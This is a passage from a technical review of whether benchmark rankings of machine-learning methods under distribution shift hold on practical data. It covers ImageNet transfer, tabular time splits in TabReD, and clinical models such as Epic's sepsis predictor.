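A and B tie on a leaderboard, but a better last layer could cut A's error to 12% and B's only to 27%. The calculation requires labels from the test domains, so it can explain a ranking but not predict one. Galstyan and colleagues also assume that every label is equally common in each domain, which is untrue of many real shifts.

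They used the method to examine domain-invariant features, which look the same whichever domain an image comes from. CORAL and several other methods are designed to produce such features, in the hope that a classifier will then work in new domains too. The team measured invariance by training another classifier to guess the domain from the features.

On a version of Colored MNIST where each domain had its own digit colors, all the methods made the training domains indistinguishable, but nearly all left the unseen domain easy to recognize, usually with error above 80% there. The exception was ordinary training with a penalty on statistical dependence between features and domain, which had a test error of 9% at a penalty strength near 1. At a strength of 0.1, its error stayed above 70%, and much stronger penalties destroyed the useful features as well. This method could rank first or fail like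 the others, depending on that one hyperparameter.

Models failed on Camelyon17 for a different reason. For the better models, most of the error on unseen hospitals came from features that no longer separated tumor from healthy tissue, and invariance did not correlate with test error. Even ordinary training made the hospitals harder to tell apart after the first few epochs, and from then on the quality of the features at unseen hospitals varied widely.

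Galstyan and colleagues then froze the features of a self-supervised ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet, and trained only the last layer on the tissue images. These are the error rates in percent:

| Training | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of a whole network from random weights | 16.4 | 28.7 |
| Ordinary training on frozen features | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| Group DRO on frozen features | 14.0 | 7.8 |
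| IRM on frozen features | 14.7 | 8.1 |

Switching to frozen features from a different pretrained network lowered the error at the test hospital by 21 points, while the three methods used on those features were within half a point of one another. The improvement could have come from the network's design, its pretraining or the freezing, because the team changed all three. At the validation hospital, the improvement was only 2.6 points.

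This result complicates the Tsinghua team's test for leakage. Frozen features from ImageNet pretraining worked well on Camelyon17, even though ImageNet contains images of everyday objects and animals rather than lymph-node slides. Good performance with frozen features therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the pretraining data resembled the test domain.

Galstyan and colleagues conclude that domain-invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient for success in new domains. They also checked whether a separate validation domain helps in choosing a model. On Colored MNIST, the correlation between validation and test accuracy ranged from 0.98 for the dependence penalty to 0.31 for a method that trains features to prevent a classifier from identifying the domain, while on Camelyon17 there was essentially no correlation.

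### When some training labels are wrong

Changing label quality can give specialized methods a large advantage. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low) studies networks big enough to memorize every training label, including the wrong ones.

Suppose 1,000 training photos have a stable feature that always matches the true label and a shortcut that matches it 99% of the time. A model that uses the stable feature has nothing to memorize, while one that uses the shortcut must memorize 10 exceptions. Now flip a random 25% of the labels. The stable model has to memorize 250 examples and the shortcut model 255, so the stable feature saves only 5. With n examples, a shortcut that is right for a share γ of them, and a share η of flipped labels, the saving is

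n(1 - γ)(1 - 2η).

If the shortcut is easier to learn, that small advantage may no longer keep ordinary training from using it. IRM resists the shortcut because its penalty makes memorization difficult by reversing the training step once the model becomes too confident about an example.

Qiao and Low tested this in DomainBed by flipping training labels and choosing models with labeled data from the test domain. On the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, with no flipped labels, ordinary training scored 97.1% and IRM 96.8%. The table shows accuracy in percent with 25% of the training labels flipped:

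| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 39.5 | 73.2 | 48.3 | 24.7 |
| PACS | 74.5 | 71.0 | 74.7 | 75.2 |
| VLCS | 71.9 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| Office-Home | 54.9 | 53.9 | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 48.5 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 51.3 |

IRM scores 33.7 points higher than ordinary training on Colored MNIST but lower on all four other datasets. Mixup ranks last on Colored MNIST and first or joint first on the others. On Office-Home, the order of the four methods is the reverse of their order on Colored MNIST. IRM also failed to help on Waterbirds with 10% of labels flipped, scoring 58.8% on the worst group compared with 61.4% for ordinary training.

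Differences in memorization may explain this. On Colored MNIST, ordinary training reproduced 74.5% of the wrong labels and IRM only 26.8%. On Waterbirds, where the researchers used pretrained networks and stopped training early, the figures were 58.4% and 54.3%, so IRM had little advantage. Qiao and Low also point out that a real shortcut may be harder to learn than color. In CelebA, for instance, gender may be harder to recognize than blond hair.

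Training length matters too. Group DRO beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST after 5,000 steps, but when Qiao and Low extended training to 20,000 steps, group DRO also memorized many wrong labels. Their group DRO scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were well below those in earlier work. They attribute this to a search that missed good hyperparameters, and suggest that model selection could matter more than the choice of method.

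### Whether a test domain is still unseen

Web-scale pretraining makes it much harder to keep a test domain unseen. CLIP models learn from web images and their captions. The images include sketches, cartoons and paintings as well as photos, and may include a benchmark's own images. Zhang and colleagues found the NICO++ photos through search engines, so a web crawler could have collected the same files.

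*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues more broadly that using a pretrained model brings its entire pretraining dataset into the experiment. It adds that benchmarking domain generalization is contradictory in any case, because researchers who repeatedly evaluate on the new domain are already using it to develop their methods.

Removing test-like images from the pretraining data is a direct way to measure their effect. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed duplicates from LAION-400M, a public web collection. They ranked the remaining images by similarity to a test set, such as the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, and trained new CLIP models after removing either the most or the least similar images. They did the same with a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet training photos.

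Removing training images similar to the test set lowered accuracy more than removing dissimilar or random ones. The comparison with random removal matters because any cut in the training data could lower accuracy. The choice of images to remove also affected CLIP more than the ResNet. CLIP's accuracy on such a test set therefore depends partly on training on similar images, although this comparison alone doesn't establish that those images account for most of its accuracy.

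The experiment changes the pretraining data but not the method of adapting the model afterward, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of methods would change. It could, because when the web data contain many sketches, a method that preserves pretrained features has an advantage on sketches over one that replaces them. A company that sorts product pictures might see the same advantage in deployment, but a hospital whose scans have never been online might not.

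## Rankings tested on data from real applications

The comparisons in the previous section changed the protocol but kept the research datasets. Other studies check whether a research benchmark's ranking of methods holds on data collected for a practical purpose, such as screening patients for eye disease or estimating when a grocery order will arrive. None of these studies tracked a model in deployment, but their data are closer to what a user would have.

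### ImageNet networks on six practical tasks

For more than a decade, researchers compared network architectures (designs) by their accuracy on ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested whether the resulting ranking holds on six practical tasks. They chose images that specialists had collected with an application in mind, rather than photos that researchers had taken from the web to build benchmarks. Four of the datasets come from competitions on Kaggle, a website where organizations post data and rank contestants' predictions.

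The team compared 19 architectures, with ImageNet accuracy ranging from 56.5% for AlexNet, from 2012, to 83.4% for EfficientNet B4. They started each network with weights learned on ImageNet, then trained it on labeled images from the target task. They tried 60 combinations of training settings for each network and reported the best score on held-out images.

Fang and colleagues retrained every network on the target dataset, so their study tests whether rankings transfer, but not whether networks are robust without retraining. Their setup matches that of a clinic that adapts a network to its own labeled scans, but not one that buys a finished model. The test images also came from the same sources as the images used for retraining. For example, the camera-trap dataset includes photos from locations outside the training set, but they used only photos from locations in it.

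The slopes and ordinary correlations in the table cover the 14 networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy. The last column gives the rank correlation for the same 14, computed from the published scores.

| Task | Slope | Correlation | Rank correlation, all 19 | Rank correlation, best 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.58 | -0.02 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.30 | -0.04 |
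| Proteins in microscope images (Human Protein Atlas) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Melanoma in photos of skin | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

A slope of 0.11 means that 10 more points of ImageNet accuracy go with about 1.1 more points on the camera-trap photos. On four of the six tasks, the slope is 0.05 or less.

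The ImageNet ranking is somewhat useful across all 19 networks, because AlexNet and a few very small networks do badly on almost every task. But someone choosing a network today would probably ignore those. Among the other 14, the rank correlation with ImageNet is close to zero on four tasks.

Even the highest slope depends on a single network. DeiT-tiny, a small transformer, scores 57.8 on the protein images, while most of the others score between 67 and 70. It also has the second-lowest ImageNet accuracy of the 14 networks, so it lowers the left end of the fitted line. Without DeiT-tiny, the slope computed from the published scores falls from 0.29 to 0.01.

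Noise could explain some of the disorder in the rankings, since the eye-disease scores come from only 732 images. It is a poor explanation for the camera-trap results, where the test set has 15,215 photos and the 14 networks score between 68.8% and 78.5%. VGG-16, a design from 2014, scores 75.9% on these photos and EfficientNet B4 scores 73.5%, although EfficientNet B4 is 10 points ahead on ImageNet. Architecture clearly matters on this task, but ImageNet accuracy doesn't show which network to choose.

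How well the ImageNet ranking predicts performance also depends on the measure used. Only 8.8% of the skin photos show melanoma, so the competition used AUC rather than accuracy. When Fang and colleagues switched to accuracy, the networks' ranking matched the ImageNet ranking more closely. A clinic that relied on accuracy would have more confidence in the ImageNet ranking than it should. By contrast, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on the validity of benchmark results, finds that rankings on ImageNet itself are largely the same under several measures of accuracy.

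### Whether better scores were still possible

If a task is easy, every good network will score close to the maximum, so a flat slope is not evidence about which networks are better. This probably happened on the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored more than 98.5%.

To check for such a ceiling on the eye-disease task, Fang and colleagues submitted some of their networks to Kaggle. The competition measured agreement with clinicians' grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. These are the scores on the private leaderboard, which covers 85% of the competition's test images:

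| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Winning entry, a combination of several networks | 0.936 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 from the winning entry, on its own | 0.927 |
| Fang and colleagues' Inception-ResNet v2, with improved training | 0.896 |
| Their ResNet-50, with improved training | 0.896 |
| Their ResNet-152, with improved training | 0.890 |

"Improved training" means larger images, extra data from an earlier competition and more augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). The networks from the main experiment scored at least 0.03 lower. The winner had also trained the same Inception-ResNet v2 design to a much higher score than Fang and colleagues did. Scores therefore had plenty of room to improve, but using architectures that do better on ImageNet did not improve them.

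There was room for improvement on other tasks as well. In the cassava competition, the winner's EfficientNet B4 and much smaller MobileNet scored 89.5% and 89.4%, while a combination of networks reached 91.3%. On the camera-trap photos, a large CLIP model with extra augmentation scored 83.4%, about five points above the best of the 19 networks. But CLIP's web-scale pretraining did not reliably improve results by itself. With a ResNet-50, it did better than ImageNet pretraining on three tasks and worse on the other three.

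Augmentation raised ResNet-50's score on the eye-disease leaderboard from 0.867 to 0.900. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen edits, raised its accuracy on the camera-trap photos from 72.0% to 73.6%. Pretraining with another method, AugMix, raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered camera-trap accuracy by 0.4 points. Extra augmentation did little for the two DeiT networks the team tested.

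ResNet-50 scored about 0.92 on images that the team had held out at random, but only 0.867 on the leaderboard with similarly simple augmentation. The comparison is rough because the two runs differed in image size and training data. It still suggests that the competition's hidden images differed from its training images in ways that the main experiment's random split did not reproduce.

Scores on other practical tasks predicted a network's performance better than ImageNet accuracy did. For each dataset, Fang and colleagues averaged every network's scores on the other five, after putting them on a common scale. On the camera-trap photos, this average had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the actual scores, compared with 0.58 for ImageNet accuracy. On the eye-disease images, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.30. ImageNet accuracy was the better predictor only on EuroSAT. ConvNeXt-tiny, third on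 ImageNet, came first on three tasks and second on two others. A user with few labeled images might therefore learn more from results on several practical datasets than from a single large benchmark, although these correlations again include the weak networks.

### The same order on ImageNot

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) obtained a much more encouraging result. They built a dataset that matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but differs in other respects. Its classes are largely unrelated nouns and exclude every class in ImageNet, which has many closely related classes, including 147 kinds of dog.

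The images come from LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion web images with captions. Salaudeen and Hardt used a language model to find captions that resembled the dictionary definition of each class. Nobody checked the images, so many labels are wrong. The best network scored about 50%, compared with about 85% on ImageNet.

Six architectures trained on ImageNot from random weights ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. They were AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNet-V2-L and ConvNeXt-L, and all had the same tuning budget and the same small set of adjustable settings. Each architecture's improvement over the earlier ones was also similar on the two datasets. Six architectures have 720 possible orders, so an exact match is very unlikely to be luck.

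Wrong labels can lower every score without changing the order. Suppose a network is right on a share a of correctly labeled images, and a share r of the test images have random labels. With 1,000 classes, the network will almost never match a random label, so its measured accuracy is about

(1 - r)a.

If r is 40%, networks with true accuracies of 80% and 70% score 48% and 42%. Both scores are much lower, but the better network still ranks first. Salaudeen and Hardt therefore judge a benchmark by its ranking rather than its accuracy figures.

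ImageNot resembles deployment less than the six practical tasks do. Its classes have no particular use, and each network was trained and tested on images from the same collection. It can show whether researchers would have preferred the same architectures if they had spent the decade working on a different set of web images.

### What could reconcile the two results

The six ImageNot architectures span ten years of progress, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, and large performance differences are more likely than small ones to persist on a new dataset. This explains part of the contrast, since Fang and colleagues also found a more consistent ranking when they included the weakest networks.

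The wide spacing between architectures doesn't explain everything, though, because it did not guarantee a stable order when Fang and colleagues tested networks from the same six families: AlexNet, VGG-16, DenseNet-121, ResNet-152, ConvNeXt-tiny and EfficientNet B4. For these six alone, the rank correlation between ImageNet and the practical tasks, computed from the published scores, ranges from 0.20 on the camera traps to 0.77 on melanoma. AlexNet comes last on every task, but the other five change places. Six networks is a small sample, and these are not the exact versions that Salaudeen and Hardt used.

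Another difference is that the ImageNot networks started from random weights, while Fang and colleagues used pretrained ones. Pretraining could narrow the gaps between architectures by giving all of them useful features. But Fang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 500 networks, by Tuggener and colleagues, in which the networks followed the ImageNet order less closely when they trained from scratch than when they started with ImageNet weights. The datasets in that study included several from outside the web.

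The kind of image is a more promising explanation. ImageNot and ImageNet both contain ordinary pictures from the web. Kornblith and colleagues had found that networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on 12 other datasets, and Fang and colleagues found that the images in all 12 came mostly from the web. When Fang and colleagues applied their own training procedure to one of these datasets, CIFAR-10, they again found a strong correlation. Their training procedure is therefore unlikely to explain the weaker correlations they found on the practical tasks. CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes, so a small number of classes doesn't explain the difference either.

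A dataset's distance from ImageNet is not enough to predict whether model rankings will hold on it. Of the six practical datasets, the satellite images are the closest to ImageNet by Fréchet inception distance (152) and the protein images are the furthest (231). Yet the slope is zero on the satellite images and highest on the protein images, although most of the protein slope is due to one model, DeiT-tiny.

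The ImageNet ranking held on tasks similar to sorting ordinary product photos, so a shop that does this has more reason to rely on the ranking than a laboratory that sorts microscope images. The laboratory could instead test a few good architectures on its own labeled images.

### TabReD and data from working systems

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) studied how well progress on tabular benchmarks carries over to industrial data. They first audited 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks, including TableShift and Wild-Tab.

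In eleven datasets, information from the test data leaked into training. One of them records how many shared bicycles are in use at a given time. If a researcher splits it at random, a model can be trained on the demand at 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. on one day, then tested on 3 p.m. the same day. In deployment, it would have to predict the 3 p.m. demand without data from 4 p.m.

Wild-Tab uses weather data from the Shifts collection, and the in-distribution part of that data has another leak. If the leak raised in-distribution scores, the drop in performance under shift would look larger than it is.

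Another 13 datasets were synthetic or of unknown origin, and 25 held data that was not really tabular, such as images stored as rows of numbers. Of the datasets without any of these problems, 53 may have changed over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test a model on later records.

TabReD consists of eight timestamped datasets, four from Kaggle competitions and four from production systems at a large technology company. The typical dataset has 261 features, compared with 23 in TableShift, because companies add many calculated features, such as a restaurant's past cooking times. For the company's datasets, Rubachev and colleagues used exactly the same features as the production systems.

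All models are trained on earlier records, validated on somewhat later ones, and tested on the latest. The table shows results for XGBoost and four neural networks. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a simple standard network, and MLP-PLR adds a learned way of representing numbers. TabR looks up similar training rows and uses their labels to make its prediction. The last column shows an MLP trained with CORAL. The first three tasks are scored by AUC, where higher is better, and the other five by typical error, where lower is better.

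| Task | XGBoost | MLP | MLP-PLR | TabR | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer buys home insurance | 0.9601 | 0.9500 | 0.9621 | 0.9487 | 0.9498 |
| Shopper redeems a discount offer | 0.5763 | 0.6015 | 0.5957 | 0.5943 | 0.6004 |
| Borrower defaults | 0.8670 | 0.8545 | 0.8568 | 0.8501 | 0.8549 |
| Price of a home in Moscow | 0.2419 | 0.2508 | 0.2438 | 0.2820 | 0.2645 |
| Cooking time of a restaurant order | 0.4823 | 0.4820 | 0.4812 | 0.4828 | 0.4821 |
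| Arrival time of a grocery order | 0.5468 | 0.5504 | 0.5527 | 0.5514 | 0.5498 |
| Travel time by car | 0.1616 | 0.1622 | 0.1616 | 0.1639 | 0.1622 |
| Temperature | 1.4671 | 1.5470 | 1.5177 | 1.4666 | 1.5591 |

Some advances from earlier research also helped on this data. MLP-PLR beat the plain MLP on six of the eight tasks, and averaging several MLP-PLR networks gave the best average rank of all 18 methods. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost took the next three places. This agrees with TableShift, where no method consistently beat these tree models.

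Other advances did not carry over to TabReD. On an earlier benchmark, TabR, a similar method called ModernNCA, and longer training with altered copies of the data had all clearly beaten the plain MLP, one of the simplest networks available. On TabReD, TabR did worse than the plain MLP on every task except temperature, and the longer training rarely helped.

Rubachev and colleagues suggest two reasons for TabR's decline. Old rows may become less useful for predicting new cases as conditions change, and many noisy or overlapping features may make it harder to find similar rows. The two benchmarks differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

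TabReD also tests the methods that had the highest averages on two earlier shift benchmarks, CORAL in DomainBed and DFR in SubpopBench. For CORAL, Rubachev and colleagues divided the training records into nine periods and treated each as a domain. For DFR, they retrained the last layer on the latest 20% of the training records. Neither method improved on the plain MLP overall. However, DFR succeeded in SubpopBench by balancing classes or subgroups, so TabReD tested a modified version under a different kind of shift.

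### Random splits against time splits

To find out how much the split itself matters, Rubachev and colleagues made three time splits of the same datasets by sliding a window along the records, and three random splits with the same numbers of training, validation and test rows. They compared XGBoost, the MLP, MLP-PLR and a version of TabR, with 15 random seeds for each split.

XGBoost's advantage over the MLP networks was smaller under time splits than under random splits on six of the eight datasets: insurance, offers, housing, cooking times, grocery deliveries and temperature. In the main results, which use a time split, XGBoost still has 3.3% less error than MLP-PLR on temperature and 1.1% less on grocery deliveries, but it falls behind on insurance, offers and cooking times. TabR beat the plain MLP on insurance and cooking times under random splits, but is slightly behind it on both in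 the main results.

Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree models may be less robust to change over time, or better at exploiting the leaks that random splits create. Either way, a random split would make XGBoost and TabR look better relative to the MLP networks than they would be on later records. Many of the differences are small, though. On cooking times, the best and worst of the four methods in the main results are 0.3% apart, so choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

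Scores also varied more between random seeds under the time splits, most clearly for housing, grocery deliveries and offers. Researchers therefore need more runs to rank models reliably on later data than on randomly held-out data.

As with the yearbook photos in Wild-Time, later test data was not always harder to predict. Errors on the insurance and housing data rose as the test records became more recent, but errors on the loan data fell, perhaps because later outcomes were easier to predict. Cooking times were hardest to predict at certain times of day.

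Of the studies in this section, TabReD comes closest to deployment. It uses features from working systems and tests models only on later records. But it measures prediction error rather than outcomes such as the number of late deliveries, and it does not update the models during the test period. Rubachev and colleagues also randomly sampled the largest datasets to make tuning feasible, keeping, for example, 228,000 of 10.6 million restaurant orders. A method that benefits from more data might rank higher in the full system. They note that the benchmark leaves out medicine, science and social data, so it is a weaker guide for a hospital than for a delivery company.

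### Which records to train on before the test

In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) accepted TabReD's use of later periods for testing but questioned how it uses the earlier records. Suppose a company has records from January to October and wants predictions for November and December. Under TabReD's approach, the model would train on January to August and be validated on September and October, so it would never train on the two most recent months of records.

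Cai and Ye first tried choosing the validation records at random from the whole period before the test. In the example, the model would train on most of the records from every month up to October. Unlike in TabReD's random splits, the test records still come from November and December, so no information about them can leak into training.

The change improved scores by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods. To find out why, Cai and Ye separated two possible causes and tested each with MLP-PLR, ModernNCA and TabM, a network that acts like an ensemble of MLPs:

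- Training lag is the time between the last training record and the test. Removing it while keeping the same validation and test records improved scores by an average of 1.62%.
- Validation bias arises when the validation records are closer in time to the training records than the test records are. Reducing it improved scores by an average of 0.59%.

Cai and Ye then designed a split that avoids the lag without choosing rows at random. In the example, the model would train on March to October and validate on January and February. This works if conditions two months before the training period differ from it about as much as conditions two months after. They found that this was roughly true when records were spread evenly over time. The new split improved scores by 2.18%, almost the same as random selection. Compared with TabReD's split, it raised the standard deviation of the scores by 17%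 on average, while random selection raised it by 154%.

The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. In the experiment on training lag, nearly all of the gain comes from two datasets, housing and discount offers. On housing, removing the lag lowered ModernNCA's error by 14% and MLP-PLR's by 10%. Across the other six datasets, the average gain for the three methods, computed from the published scores, is only 0.03%. Recent records probably help when prices are moving quickly, but these results do not show that they matter much for every industrial task.

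The gains can change which method is best. On housing, TabM had the lowest error of the three methods with the training lag and the highest without it:

| Method | Error with the lag | Error without the lag |
|---|---|---|
| TabM | 0.2587 | 0.2448 |
| MLP-PLR | 0.2629 | 0.2375 |
| ModernNCA | 0.2836 | 0.2430 |

Across all eight datasets, the order is more stable. The next table lists the ten methods that appear in both papers by average rank. An equals sign marks a tie.

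| Method | TabReD's split | Random validation rows | Cai and Ye's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1 | 1= | 2 |
| LightGBM | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| CatBoost | 3 | 1= | 1 |
| MLP-PLR | 4 | 5= | 5 |
| FT-Transformer | 5 | 5= | 6 |
| MLP | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| ModernNCA | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| TabR | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| SNN | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| DCNv2 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

TabReD's ranking has a rank correlation of 0.80 with the ranking under random validation and 0.88 with the one under Cai and Ye's split. Tree models stay near the top in all three. ModernNCA is the only method that moves far, from seventh to third or fourth, which fits the idea that a method that looks up training rows needs recent ones. TabR works in a similar way but hardly moves. The two teams also prepared some features differently, so the split does not explain every change in rank.

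The plain MLP's average gain of 3.50% under the new split is misleading because much of it comes from the loan data. In Cai and Ye's version of the experiment, the MLP did no better than guessing on that data under TabReD's split, with an AUC of 0.47. The new split raised the AUC to 0.55, which is still very poor but counts as a 16% improvement. Without the loan data, the average gain is about 1.7%.

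A split without the lag is more relevant to a company that can retrain just before it deploys a model. TabReD's split is closer to the situation of a company that has to wait before it can use its latest records, such as a lender that learns only months later whether a borrower has defaulted. The size of the gap between training and test data should be based on the length of that delay.

Cai and Ye also looked for a better way to use the dates themselves. Giving a network the date as a single number slightly lowered average performance, and so did splitting it into year, month, day and smaller units. They instead represented each time t by pairs of values

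sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where T is the length of a day, week, month or year. These values repeat with each cycle, so a network can learn, for instance, that Friday evenings resemble one another. A separate optional value records the long-term trend. Together they improved the plain MLP by 1.31% and ModernNCA by 0.30%, but MLP-PLR by only 0.01%. The benefit was therefore largest for the weakest of the three networks, and adding dates narrowed the differences between them.

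## Evidence from systems in use

A direct test of whether benchmark rankings hold in deployment would rank the same training methods on a shift benchmark and again on live cases. A brief search of preprints found no such study, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. The nearest match was *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022), which generated new domains from popular benchmark datasets and found that the accuracy of domain generalization methods varied considerably across these domains. This is a reason to distrust rankings from a few benchmarks, but the generated domains are no closer to deployment than the benchmarks are.

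The available evidence therefore covers only parts of the question. Some studies compare several training methods on records from later years or other hospitals but never deploy the resulting models. Others follow a system in use but include only one or two models. The best evidence of both kinds comes from medicine.

### Later patients at one hospital

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested whether robust training methods protect a hospital's models against change over time. They divided intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, the database behind Wild-Time's two hospital tasks, into four three-year periods from 2008 to 2019. Four hours after a patient's admission, a model predicted death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, mechanical ventilation within a day, or sepsis (organ damage caused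 by the body's response to an infection) within a week.

Models trained in the ordinary way on data from 2008–2010 did worse on later patients. The largest drop in AUROC (called AUC in Wild-Time's mortality task) was 0.090, for sepsis in 2017–2019.

Guo and colleagues then trained models on data from 2008–2016 and tested them on data from 2017–2019. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, IRM, CORAL, MMD and adversarial learning, which trains features to hide the period a patient comes from. They also tested versions of the last three that used up to 1,500 unlabeled patients from the test period. Some models did significantly better than ordinary training and others did significantly worse, so the robust methods had no general advantage.

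To show what this means for patients, the researchers estimated the results for 100 people admitted in 2017–2019, of whom 11 develop sepsis. A model raises an alarm if it puts the risk above 10%. The first row gives the performance that doctors would have expected from the original test:

| Training records | Method | Test records | Missed cases, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
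| 2008–2010 | Ordinary training | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | Ordinary training | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | Ordinary training | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016 and 1,500 unlabeled patients | Adversarial learning | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | Ordinary training | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Newer training records prevented two missed cases and three false alarms. Adversarial learning prevented one more false alarm.

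Results from DomainBed and WILDS had already given good reason to expect this near-tie. The explanation may also be similar, because hyperparameter search tended to choose penalties so weak that they hardly affected training. Stronger penalties did not help.

Wild-Time would have been a less reliable guide. On its mortality task, which uses records from the same medical center, CORAL, group DRO and IRM beat ordinary training by three to five points. Guo and colleagues found no such general advantage, and they found that time had a larger effect for sepsis and long stays than for mortality. The two studies used different patients, features and cutoff years, so even a benchmark from a user's own hospital may not be similar enough to the user's task.

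Guo and colleagues may be too dismissive in describing all the differences between methods as relatively small. The differences range from -0.003 to 0.050 in AUROC, and the largest is as large as the greatest gain from adding the records of 2011–2016, which was 0.049. In their abstract, they don't specify which sign favors the robust methods.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who also built SubpopBench, made a much larger comparison between sites in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or sex and race together), six algorithms, twelve hyperparameter settings and three random seeds. They then tested the networks on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain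 and Vietnam.

AUROC in Boston correlated strongly with AUROC elsewhere for every combination of task and patient grouping, so a hospital that chose a network by its Boston score would usually have chosen one that also did well on the outside images. This is encouraging evidence that rankings transfer, but all the networks shared one design, and a grid of hyperparameters can include poor settings that raise the correlation.

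The ranking by fairness was much less stable. Yang and colleagues measured a fairness gap, the difference between two groups of patients in how often a model makes the more dangerous kind of error. That error is missing a sick patient if the model detects disease, or calling a sick patient healthy if it identifies healthy X-rays.

In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had only a weak positive correlation. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but -0.50 for collapsed lungs with patients grouped by both sex and race.

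A model can become less fair even when it gets worse for everyone. One network trained in California classified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. An overall accuracy score would have shown a modest loss and hidden most of the harm to women.

Salaudeen and colleagues found that a strong correlation across all chest X-rays can hide a large subset where the correlation reverses, but they had trouble describing what distinguished that subset. Here, a hospital can identify and check the groups.

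Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a fair model without data from the new hospital. They considered only networks with satisfactory AUROC and tested eight selection rules on 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient grouping. Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller fairness gaps than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the algorithms, DANN, which removes such information during training, did best. The team picked the best of the eight rules using the same 42 combinations on which it reported the improvement, so the rule needs confirmation at more hospitals.

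### Two versions of a sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, often without testing it on their own patients.

Epic developed its sepsis model on data from 2013–2015. At Michigan Medicine, the model did worse than expected on patients from 2018–2019 and produced many spurious alerts, according to *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*. After that evaluation appeared in 2021, other hospitals tested the model too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside evaluations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated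 Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools, not just the one for sepsis, generally had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside studies than in Epic's own reports.

One likely cause is that the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. This shortcut resembles using chest tubes to identify collapsed lungs, and a benchmark that held out whole hospitals could easily miss both. A better test would score only the predictions made before the doctor acted.

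Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees and let each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in live use at four American health systems. Their data cover 227,091 hospital encounters between 2023 and 2025, and the outcome follows a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. These are the results at the four outside systems:

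| Health system | AUROC | Score at which the model finds 60% of cases | Flagged patients who develop sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Epic's figures predicted the general level of performance fairly well, but not its range. The 0.10 difference between Michigan and MetroHealth is slightly larger than the biggest drop Guo and colleagues found over time. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that starts outside the hospital, which was more common at Emory and MetroHealth. A benchmark with several held-out hospitals could have shown that performance would vary, but a user would still have needed to know which of those hospitals resembled their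 own.

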